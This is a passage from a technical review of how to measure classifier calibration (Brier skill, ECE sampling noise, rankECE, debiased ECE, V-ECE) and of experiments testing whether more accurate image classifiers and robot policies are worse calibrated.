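The second form follows from Murphy's decomposition. Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for the base-rate predictor, and negative for anything worse. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time with a Brier score of 0.20, and another succeeds 97% of the time with a score of 0.04. The first policy's skill is 0.17 and the second's is −0.37, even though the second has a much better Brier score. The second policy's Brier score would have been better still if it had reported 0.97 every time.

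Brier skill removes the advantage that every forecaster gets from an easy task, but it still varies with the success rate $p$ when a policy's confidence is constant. A policy that always reports 1.0 has a skill of $-(1-p)/p$, which rises from −1 at 50% success to −0.03 at 97%. A policy that always reports 0.85 has a skill of about −0.49 at 50% success, 0 at 85%, and about −0.49 again at 97%, so its skill rises and then falls as the success rate increases.

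Skill can also change when the underlying signal does not. Suppose a policy has a warning light that stays off in 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures, whatever its success rate. At each of two success rates, we set the confidence to the true chance of success given the state of the light, so it is perfectly calibrated.

| | $p=0.50$ | $p=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with light off | 0.80 | 0.97 |
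| Confidence with light on | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| Brier skill | 0.36 | 0.17 |

As the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the Brier score and the skill both fall by about half. The lower Brier score looks like an improvement and the lower skill looks like a deterioration, but calibration is perfect in both columns and the light separates successes from failures equally well. AUROC is the only score in the table that reflects this unchanged separation.

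Skill is also unstable near 100% success because it divides by a small number. A policy with a 97% success rate fails about 15 times in 500 trials. If it happened to fail 10 times, the denominator would be 0.020, and with 20 failures it would be 0.038.

### Sampling noise

The last row of the opening table involves no miscalibration. A policy that succeeds half the time and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but in a group of 42 trials it will rarely succeed exactly 21 times. ECE uses the absolute value of each deviation, so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel.

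To estimate the size of this effect, suppose $N$ trials fall into $M$ equal groups and every trial has confidence $p$ and true success probability $p$. The success rate in a group of $N/M$ trials has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)M/N}$. If we approximate its distribution with a normal curve, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ standard deviations. The expected ECE is therefore

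$$E[\text{measured ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{N}}.$$

Zollo and Zemel ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of robot model and task set, and divided each combination's trials into 12 groups of about 42. At 50% success, the standard deviation of a group's success rate is 0.077, so the noise floor is 0.062. The two numbers are 0.055 and 0.044 at 85% success, and 0.026 and 0.021 at 97%. An exact binomial calculation also gives a noise floor of 0.021 at 97%, where the normal approximation could be unreliable because a group has only one or two failures on average.

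Among perfectly calibrated policies with success rates above 50%, the more successful ones tend to have a lower measured ECE. Halving the ECE floor requires four times as many trials or a quarter as many groups. With a single group, ECE measures only the mean gap, and the floor falls to 0.018 at 50% success.

The floor also depends on how informative the confidence is. At 50% success, outcomes within each group are more predictable with the warning light, and the floor drops from 0.062 to about 0.05.

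Subtracting the floor from every measured ECE would be wrong, because noise adds less to the score when the true gap is large. At 85% success, a true gap of 0.03 in every group gives an average measured ECE of about 0.05, but a true gap of 0.10 gives 0.102. With the larger gap, noise rarely reverses the sign of a group's measured gap, so most of it cancels between groups.

### Estimating calibration error with less bias

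*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the worst-case bias of any estimator of the true squared ECE, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the success rate at that exact confidence. If a model can report any value in some interval around $c$, then without further assumptions every estimator has a worst-case bias of at least $c(1-c)/2$. For $c=0.5$ that is 0.125, and more data doesn't reduce it.

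The reason is that exact confidences almost never repeat. Suppose a policy reports many slightly different confidences near 0.5 and succeeds about half the time. It could be perfectly calibrated, with a squared calibration error of 0, or it could always succeed at some exact values and always fail at others, in an irregular pattern, with a squared calibration error of 0.25. If each value appears only once, the data look the same in both cases, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

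Such an irregular pattern is unlikely in practice, and Chatterjee and Barber expect standard classifiers' true success rate to change fairly smoothly with confidence. Grouping also relies on this assumption, and it introduces two opposing errors. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a group, which hides miscalibration, while sampling noise adds apparent miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for squared ECE with groups fixed in advance, the noise adds at most $M/N$ on average. In their example, with perfect calibration and confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, it adds about $M/(6N)$. With 12 groups and 500 trials, that is 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.063.

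Their alternative, rankECE, doesn't use groups. It sorts the trials by confidence, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each trial, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(y_i-c_i)(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1}).$$

If a policy is overconfident in some region, neighbouring differences there (outcome minus confidence) tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. If the policy is perfectly calibrated, the differences are independent and average zero, so their expected product is zero. Grouped ECE is positive on average even under perfect calibration, because it squares each group's noise.

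RankECE can detect miscalibration that averaging within groups conceals. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the success rate alternates between 0.2 above the confidence and 0.2 below it. With 25 cycles, the true squared error is 0.04, but an estimate using ten groups would be at most 0.016. They also tested four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, using a corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference value. Overall, RankECE was closer to the reference than grouped ECE. When each group contained 20 reviews, so that larger samples had more groups, grouped ECE stayed too high however large the sample became.

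But an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. For a perfectly calibrated policy with 50% success and 500 trials, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.011. That is larger than the 0.006 bias that rankECE removes from squared ECE with 12 groups. For robot experiments of this size, it may be better to keep the grouped estimate and correct its bias.

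Debiased ECE does this by subtracting an estimate of the noise in each group. Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed the correction in 2019, and Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write it as

$$\text{debiased squared ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[(\bar{c}_m-\bar{y}_m)^2-\frac{\bar{y}_m(1-\bar{y}_m)}{|B_m|-1}\right],$$

where $\bar{c}_m$ and $\bar{y}_m$ are the mean confidence and success rate in group $m$. Suppose a group has 42 trials with confidence 0.85 and 33 successes. The success rate is 0.786, so the squared gap is 0.0041. The correction is also 0.0041, so this group adds almost nothing to the total. A gap of 6 percentage points is about what chance would produce in a group of this size.

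For the perfectly calibrated policy with 50% success, debiased squared ECE averages zero and has a standard deviation of roughly 0.0024, much smaller than rankECE's. It can be negative in a given sample, and it still misses errors that cancel within a group. The debiasing applies only to squared ECE.

Berta, Braun and colleagues use a simple case to show that no exact correction exists for the ordinary absolute version of calibration error. If a model always reports 0.5 and its true success rate is $\theta$, its calibration error is $|\theta-0.5|$, which has a sharp corner at $\theta=0.5$. The average value of any estimator based on $N$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$, and polynomials have no corners, so no estimator can be right on average for every $\theta$.

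V-ECE, their own method, accepts some bias but makes it point downwards. It fits a recalibration function on part of the data and uses it only to guess, for each remaining trial, whether the confidence is too high or too low. It then averages $y-c$ where it guesses too low and $c-y$ where it guesses too high. Correct guesses recover the true gap on average and wrong ones reduce it, so the expected result never exceeds the true error. (In their experiments they replace negative totals with zero, which can push the average up slightly.)

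To test this on classifiers with known calibration error, Berta, Braun and colleagues took 176 yes-or-no classifiers, used a separate model to learn a realistic success rate for each confidence, and drew new outcomes from those rates. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same outcomes overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The default version's median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error. For squared error, its median estimate was only 37% of the true value, but it was still more accurate than debiased ECE.

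Another approach is to choose the number of groups from the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds groups as long as the success rate keeps rising from each group to the next. This reduces the bias from an arbitrary choice. But two models tested on the same number of trials can get different numbers of groups, and doubling the number of groups raises the noise floor by about 40%.

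The most accurate estimator is not always the best one for comparing models. When Berta, Braun and colleagues ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by absolute calibration error, estimators that tend to overestimate the error did better than V-ECE on yes-or-no tasks. This may be because a bias shared by all eight models leaves their order unchanged. But the bias differs between policies with very different success rates. On 500 trials in 12 groups, a policy that succeeds 97% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an average measured ECE of 0.03, half that of a perfectly calibrated policy that succeeds 50% of the time.

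## Controlled training experiments on classifiers

Researchers can test claim 2 (calibration worsens as a model trains towards higher success) and claim 3 (adding a calibration objective lowers success) by changing one part of a classifier's training and measuring accuracy and calibration.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

The belief that better accuracy worsens calibration goes back to a comparison by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an older five-layer network, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. ECE was 0.049 for LeNet and 0.165 for the ResNet.

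Those two networks differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. They varied the depth of ResNets with 64 filters per layer and the width of ResNets with 14 layers. Increasing depth or width could lower classification error, but it substantially raised ECE. They then added batch normalisation to a six-layer network. This technique rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread in each batch of training images. It raised accuracy slightly but worsened calibration, whether the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high or low.

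Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, comes closest to a test of claim 3. In a 110-layer ResNet, classification error was lowest at a moderate penalty, but calibration kept improving well beyond that point. An engineer who relied on weight decay alone would therefore have to give up some accuracy to get the best calibration. Temperature scaling avoids that choice, as the ECEs on CIFAR-100 show:

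| Network | ECE as trained | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet with stochastic depth, 110 layers | 0.127 | 0.010 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |

(Stochastic depth means skipping random layers during training.) Temperature scaling, which uses a single number per network, removed most of the miscalibration. Afterward, three of the four newer networks had a lower ECE than LeNet. Sampling noise alone would give an ECE of roughly 0.01 on 10,000 test images in 15 groups, so the best of them had little measurable calibration error left.

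Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that capacity or weak regularisation causes miscalibration, only that both are closely related to it. I think their experiments, which changed one feature at a time, are good evidence that both worsen the probabilities a network gives straight after training.

### How log loss keeps raising confidence

Guo and colleagues also tracked the ResNet with stochastic depth during training on CIFAR-100. Test error and test log loss both dropped when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Log loss then rose for much of the remaining training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network traded accurate probabilities for better classification accuracy.

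The explanation starts with the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the largest logit among the other labels. A positive margin means that the network chose the correct label. With two labels and margin $m$, the log loss on one example is

$$\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

Increasing the margin of a correct prediction from 2 to 4 raises the network's confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 and reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.018. The predicted class stays the same, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can therefore lower its training loss by scaling up all its logits.

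Larger logits also raise confidence on new images, including those the network misclassifies. For misclassified images, the margin is negative, and the loss grows almost in proportion to the margin's size, from 2.13 at −2 to 4.02 at −4. The training loss doesn't reflect this increase because the network misclassifies almost none of the training images.

Accuracy can improve at the same time. The gradient of the loss at margin $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Training therefore concentrates on the images closest to the boundary between labels, and moving the boundary away from them may also improve accuracy on new images.

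In an invented two-label example with the same error rates as the ResNet, every test margin has size 2 at the first point in training and size 4 at the second. Margins are positive for correct answers and negative for errors.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 29% | 27% |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.60 | 0.58 |

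The later network looks much worse before we rescale its logits but is slightly better afterward, so claim 2 holds here only for the raw probabilities. Guo and colleagues' training curve shows only the log loss before rescaling. That loss rose while classification error was falling, so overconfidence is the most likely reason.

The mechanism operates only when a network fits nearly all its training data, which agrees with Błasiok and colleagues' explanation for the older image classifiers.

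### Curvature, margins and calibration during training

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) measured calibration throughout training and compared it with the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. They estimated curvature with the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the loss's second derivatives.

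They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on CIFAR-10 using five optimizers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates). ECE on the training images and curvature both started low, rose together and later fell together. The correlation between the two over the run averaged between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimizer. On test images, the correlation was 0.96 or higher for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SAM, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss. It was only 0.15 for the widely used AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions.

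Curvature and training ECE rise and fall over the same run, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. To test whether curvature affects calibration, Morosini and colleagues changed the curvature. SAM kept it lower than ordinary training did, but training ECE peaked at about the same height. With BulkSGD, which removes the most sharply curved directions from every update, curvature reached the thousands, yet training ECE peaked lower than under ordinary training. Low curvature therefore can't be what keeps a network calibrated.

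They propose the margin as the common factor. For any example, consider the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the confidence. If the network is right, the gap is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gave the correct label. If it is wrong, the gap is its confidence in a wrong label, which is at most $1-p_y$. Averaging within groups, as ECE does, can only shrink these gaps. With $K$ labels, the softmax function also guarantees that $1-p_y \le (K-1)e^{-m}$. Together these steps give

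$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,E[e^{-m}],$$

and a similar argument bounds the curvature:

$$\lambda_{\max} \le 2C^2(K-1)\,E[e^{-m}],$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to a change in the weights. The same average appears in both bounds.

Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the first bound has a corresponding lower bound, $\text{ECE} \ge E[e^{-m}]/K$. Every group then has 100% accuracy, so training ECE is the average gap between confidence and 1, which approaches zero as margins grow. On test images, the same growth makes errors more confident, so training ECE and test ECE can move in opposite directions. Muon produced unusually large training margins, with a training ECE near zero but severe overconfidence on test images.

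The bound provides little information about test images. Each misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so it adds at least 1 to the sum of $e^{-m}$ that is averaged over the images. ECE cannot exceed 1, but with ten labels the bound does when more than one image in nine is misclassified. The larger networks that Morosini and colleagues later trained misclassified roughly 15% to 25% of their test images. They do not claim that the bounds are tight.

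Their training objective, CalMO, adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + 0.01\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2.$$

The first penalty compares the predictions for an image $x$ with those for a copy $x_{\text{adv}}$, slightly altered to raise the loss. The second discourages margins that change quickly when the image changes. Both are meant to keep margins large near a training image, since new images will rarely match it exactly.

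Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalties, using three random seeds and four optimizers. The penalties raised average accuracy with every optimizer, by 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points. Test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 with Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 with SGD. With SAM it fell only from 0.020 to 0.017, which is within the variation between runs.

If claim 3 were true, accuracy should have fallen, so this result is evidence against it, at least for this objective. But the ordinary networks got 99.5% or more of their training images right and only 75% to 85% of their test images. Networks that overfit this much could gain accuracy from almost any sensible regularisation. With SGD, the second penalty alone did about as well as both together (80.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.053, compared with 80.1% and 0.056). A network that already generalised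 well might not gain accuracy from CalMO.

The experiment also lacks a third arm needed for a fair test, ordinary training followed by recalibration, so we can't tell whether CalMO calibrates better than temperature scaling, which takes far less computation. The results come only from small image-classification tasks, partly because measuring curvature takes a lot of computation in larger networks.

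One of the paper's side experiments separates accuracy from calibration. It replaced cross-entropy with squared error on the logits, with a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other nine. Softmax turns those ideal logits into a confidence of only $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$. Because the loss fixes the scale of the logits, a network can classify its training images almost perfectly and still be severely underconfident, assigning each answer a probability of about 23%.

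### Training a network together with its calibrator

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, argue that recalibrating only after training wastes an opportunity. Training can end in many networks that fit the data equally well, and some may be easier to calibrate than others. They describe the ideal as a problem with two levels. If $f_\theta$ is the network and $c_\phi$ is the calibrator that adjusts its outputs, the aim is

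$$\min_{\phi}\; E\bigl[L_{\text{cal}}(c_\phi(f_{\theta^*}(x)), y)\bigr] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta E\bigl[L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(x), y)\bigr].$$

Ordinary recalibration trains the network (the inner problem), freezes it, and then fits the calibrator (the outer problem). Kalampalikis and colleagues instead update both the network and the calibrator at every step, with a smaller learning rate for the calibrator.

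Their practical method, COG, greatly simplifies this. The network and the calibrator minimise the same cross-entropy loss on the same training images. In the recommended version, the calibrator is the network's own final layer, which is trained more slowly than the rest, with a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times smaller depending on the network and dataset. The loss uses no held-out images, so it doesn't measure overconfidence on new images. If training the final layer slowly improves calibration, it must do so by changing which network the training produces.

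They trained 101-layer ResNets with five random seeds. These are the average test results:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Ordinary, then matrix scaling | 90.7% | 0.28 | 46.4% | 19.10 |
| Joint (COG, final layer) | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

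On CIFAR-10, joint training lowered ECE from 0.074 to 0.053 but reduced accuracy by 0.6 points. Matrix scaling, which is applied after training and multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted vector, lowered ECE to 0.007 without reducing accuracy.

CIFAR-100 gave the opposite result. Joint training lowered ECE from 0.266 to 0.080 and raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Matrix scaling failed, which is unsurprising with 10,100 parameters fitted on about 2,500 images. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, yet it left an ECE of 0.189. Guo and colleagues got between 0.010 and 0.023 with the same method on the same dataset. Their networks were different, but a gap this large suggests that the temperature was badly fitted, so joint training may have beaten a weak baseline.

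Kalampalikis and colleagues trained the ordinary networks with a learning rate of 0.0001, but for joint training on these two datasets they tuned the rates and used 0.001 for every layer except the last. This tenfold difference could account for some or all of the change in accuracy, in either direction. With another architecture, a Wide ResNet, joint training reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 67.9% on CIFAR-100.

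Their test on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, comes closer to changing only one variable, because both arms used a main learning rate of 0.0001. Joint training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 73.5% to 75.0% and lowered log loss from 0.81 to 0.76. Temperature scaling also brought log loss to 0.76, so here joint training gave no better probabilities than recalibration.

The results under distribution shift are less favourable. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained ResNet had an accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary one. The jointly trained network also had a higher log loss, at 1.57 compared with 1.19 for the ordinary network after temperature scaling.

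### Label smoothing, focal loss and accuracy-versus-uncertainty losses

Earlier researchers tried to stop overconfidence by changing which predictions minimise the loss. Label smoothing does this by changing the targets. With ten labels and a smoothing value of 0.1 spread evenly across them, the target is 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each wrong label. The loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 91 \approx 4.5$ and rises at larger margins.

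Focal loss keeps the original targets but multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an image whose correct label already has probability $p_y = 0.9$ contributes a hundredth of its original loss, so training does less to increase its margin.

Morosini and colleagues tried both losses in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Each cell gives test accuracy and then ECE.

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
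|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2%, 0.081 | 81.0%, 0.082 | 78.0%, 0.029 |
| AdamW | 80.7%, 0.061 | 85.8%, 0.059 | 80.5%, 0.042 |
| Muon | 80.3%, 0.065 | 82.4%, 0.045 | 78.7%, 0.025 |
| SAM | 85.0%, 0.020 | 86.2%, 0.067 | 84.0%, 0.089 |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under every optimizer, but it clearly improved calibration only with Muon. Focal loss cut ECE substantially with SGD and Muon. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with Muon, and its accuracy gain with SGD was no larger than the variation between runs. With SAM, both losses made calibration much worse, probably because the network was already close to calibrated and reducing its confidence further made it underconfident.

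Label smoothing can overshoot in this way. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that it raised ECE from 0.033 to 0.068 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The network was right 96% of the time, but the smoothed targets trained it toward about 91% confidence.

In the same study, label smoothing changed the accuracy of the 101-layer ResNets by less than a percentage point on each of three datasets. Its log loss was higher than that of temperature scaling on SVHN (0.23 against 0.19) and CIFAR-10 (0.43 against 0.38), and lower only on CIFAR-100 (1.58 against 1.78), where the temperature looks badly fitted. So recalibrating the ordinary network removed most of label smoothing's advantage over ordinary training. Morosini and colleagues made no such comparison for focal loss, and their results don't show whether the lower ECE was worth the loss of accuracy.

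Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, added a penalty based on four kinds of prediction. They call a prediction certain if its entropy (how widely the network spreads its probability over the labels) is below a threshold. If $n_{AC}$ and $n_{AU}$ count the accurate predictions that are certain and uncertain, and $n_{IC}$ and $n_{IU}$ count the inaccurate ones, the penalty is

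$$L_{\text{AvUC}} = \log\left(1+\frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right).$$

Training replaces the counts with smooth approximations, because counts have no useful gradient. The penalty falls as more right answers become certain and more wrong answers become uncertain. Krishnan and Tickoo report that accuracy stayed the same or improved, and that calibration under distribution shift was better than with existing methods. They chose to test under distribution shift because temperature scaling is less reliable there, so their claim covers a harder case than recalibration on familiar images.

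The penalty rewards discrimination more directly than calibration. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, with confidence 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.6 on every wrong one. With a threshold between these values, the penalty computed from the counts is zero and AUROC is 1. But the answers with confidence 0.6 are all wrong, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13. Platt scaling could move the 0.6 close to 0 and the 0.99 close to 1 without retraining.

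## Comparisons across many trained classifiers

Guo and colleagues' 2017 results led many readers to believe that better models tend to be worse calibrated. Since then, other groups have compared many trained networks on the same images. Some found that the more accurate networks were better calibrated, some found that they were worse calibrated, and some found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from which networks the groups chose, whether those networks were over- or underconfident, and whether the groups recalibrated them before comparing them.

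Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.3 million training images. Engineers first trained many of the networks on another, usually larger, collection, a step called pretraining, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

### Newer families and larger models

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to fit a temperature for each classifier and another 40,000 to measure ECE in 100 equal groups.

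Three of the most accurate families they tested were the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence; MLP-Mixer, which also doesn't use convolutions (small filters that slide across the image); and BiT, a group of large convolutional ResNets. All three were better calibrated than AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and than the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested. So by 2021, newer, more accurate networks did not generally tend to be worse calibrated.

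Within most families, though, larger networks were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. A small ViT had an accuracy of 80.6% and an ECE of 0.010, compared with 88.2% and 0.017 for a large one. Sampling noise can't explain the higher ECE, because it adds less to the ECE of the more accurate network. Longer pretraining also raised one BiT network's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.4% and its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The exception among the families was ResNeXt-WSL, which was pretrained on social media hashtags and whose larger networks were better on both measures.

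Claim 1 therefore held weakly within most families and failed between them. Changing the size of a BiT network did not make it as well calibrated as a ViT of the same accuracy, and neither did more pretraining data. As the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 12.8 million and then 300 million images, the smallest BiT became more accurate, but its ECE after temperature scaling barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the difference between families.

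The number of groups used to compute ECE can reverse the measured relationship between accuracy and calibration within a model family. After temperature scaling, ECE and classification error followed a nearly straight line across the BiT networks, but the line sloped up or down depending on the number of groups. With enough groups, sampling noise raises ECE more for the less accurate networks, so the more accurate ones look better calibrated even if their true calibration error is higher.

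Minderer and colleagues also asked which network a user should choose when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In their scenario, the user can reject the least confident predictions, as a clinic might refer difficult scans to a doctor, but each rejection carries a fixed penalty. They compared the largest and smallest BiT models, whose error rates differ by 8 percentage points and whose ECEs differ by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of predictions.

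This is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems, because the scenario rejects a fixed share of predictions. Only the order of the confidences affects which ones are rejected, so the scenario tests accuracy and discrimination together. Calibration would also matter if, for example, a clinic referred every scan with a confidence below 0.9.

### The range of accuracy

Public networks differ in training as well as design. Tao and colleagues reduced the differences in training by using a library of convolutional networks that other researchers had generated systematically. One part of the library has 6,466 distinct designs that vary the connections between layers, and the other has 32,768 that vary the number of filters in each layer. Training each design separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet (120 classes, 16-by-16-pixel images) produced 117,702 networks. Within each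 part, every network trained for the same number of epochs.

Tao and colleagues found that among the CIFAR-10 networks in the first part of their library with over 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, with lower ECEs. The correlation disappeared when they included less accurate networks.

The results of one of their automated searches for accurate designs suggest a reason. The networks it found had an average accuracy of 93.9% and an ECE of 0.0420. Tao and colleagues also computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error, which is the largest absolute value of the running total of signed gaps between confidence and accuracy, so opposite errors can cancel. It was 0.0418, almost the same as the ECE, so nearly all the gaps had the same sign. The networks were presumably overconfident, as convolutional networks usually are after long training. If so, their average confidence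 was about 98%. If other accurate networks in the library are similarly confident, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by about 0.01, as it does for a policy that always reports the same confidence.

Weaker networks can break this pattern because a network that cannot fit its training images is less likely to become so confident. This would also explain how calibration error changed with network size. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose over the smallest sizes and then fell. On the reduced ImageNet, it rose from about 0.03 to 0.08 as networks got wider. Extra capacity probably raises confidence first, by letting the network fit its training images. Accuracy on new images can then rise to match that confidence on an easy dataset like CIFAR-10, but may not on a hard one.

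Tao and colleagues also searched for designs using a combined score that weighted calibration three times as heavily as accuracy. With the same search method, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.6% and ECE fell from 0.042 to 0.039. A second method produced a similar trade-off, and a third, random search, produced none. So among the top networks in this library, the best compromise lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy of a 94% accurate network by about a quarter of a point.

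A design's calibration on one dataset poorly predicted its calibration on another. Tao and colleagues ranked the designs by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The CIFAR-10 ranking had little correlation with the CIFAR-100 ranking, although both datasets contain similar small photographs. It had no correlation with the ranking on the reduced ImageNet, and a negative one among the 1,000 most accurate designs. The rankings on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, agreed better. Eleven vision transformers gave a similar result. An engineer therefore can't pick a well-calibrated architecture for one task by looking up its ECE on another.

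A network's ECE before temperature scaling also did not predict its ECE afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. Noise may account for part of this, since temperature scaling removes most of the true error and leaves small differences that are hard to measure. The measured ECE after scaling roughly doubled with 100 groups and was about five times as high with 500. Even so, a ranking of networks by raw ECE mostly reflects error that one fitted number can remove.

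### Underconfidence in recent image models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent ImageNet networks are underconfident. They tested three older designs (ResNet-50, ViT and the Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, and BEiT and EVA are transformers that learn during pretraining to fill in hidden parts of images. They measured ECE in 15 equal groups on 90% of the ImageNet validation photographs and kept the rest for recalibration.

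The newer networks were more accurate and had higher ECEs, which seems to support claim 1. For two of the six networks, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE as trained | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Hekler and colleagues describe this as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was uniform underconfidence. If all its gaps between confidence and accuracy were in that direction, its average confidence was about 77%, more than nine points below its accuracy. After temperature scaling corrected this, the more accurate network was also better calibrated, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.021. That difference is small and rests on one trained copy of each design, so it is weak evidence that accurate networks calibrate better.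 The comparison does show that claim 1 can hold for raw confidences and fail for recalibrated ones on the same pair of networks.

Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible than temperature scaling, gave lower ECEs for all six networks on ImageNet. They fit a curve from confidence to accuracy, while temperature scaling fits a single number. Temperature scaling had little effect on the Swin Transformer, which suggests that the network's miscalibration was not simply overconfidence or underconfidence.

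Underconfidence also changes whether higher accuracy raises or lowers ECE, as it did for the policy that always reports 0.85. Even if accuracy has no effect on confidence, researchers will tend to find that accuracy helps calibration in overconfident networks and conflicts with it in underconfident ones.

It isn't clear why the newer networks were underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training methods such as regularisation and data augmentation (altering the training images) as possible causes, but say they did not separate them. The size of the pretraining set probably doesn't explain the results for the two networks in the table, because both used versions of the same large ImageNet collection.

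Training methods are a better candidate for explaining why model families differ in calibration. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing, and more smoothing made the networks less confident. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, and the best amount depended on how severe the corruption was. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. In their main comparison, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with label smoothing and the only one that was strongly underconfident.

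Two ViTs with almost the same accuracy show how much calibration can differ within one type of architecture. The smaller ViT that Minderer and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 80.6% and an ECE of 0.010. The one that Hekler and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038, or 0.021 after temperature scaling. The first study divided predictions into more groups to calculate ECE, which should have raised its result, so this difference in method doesn't explain the gap. The two networks differed in patch size, training, or both.

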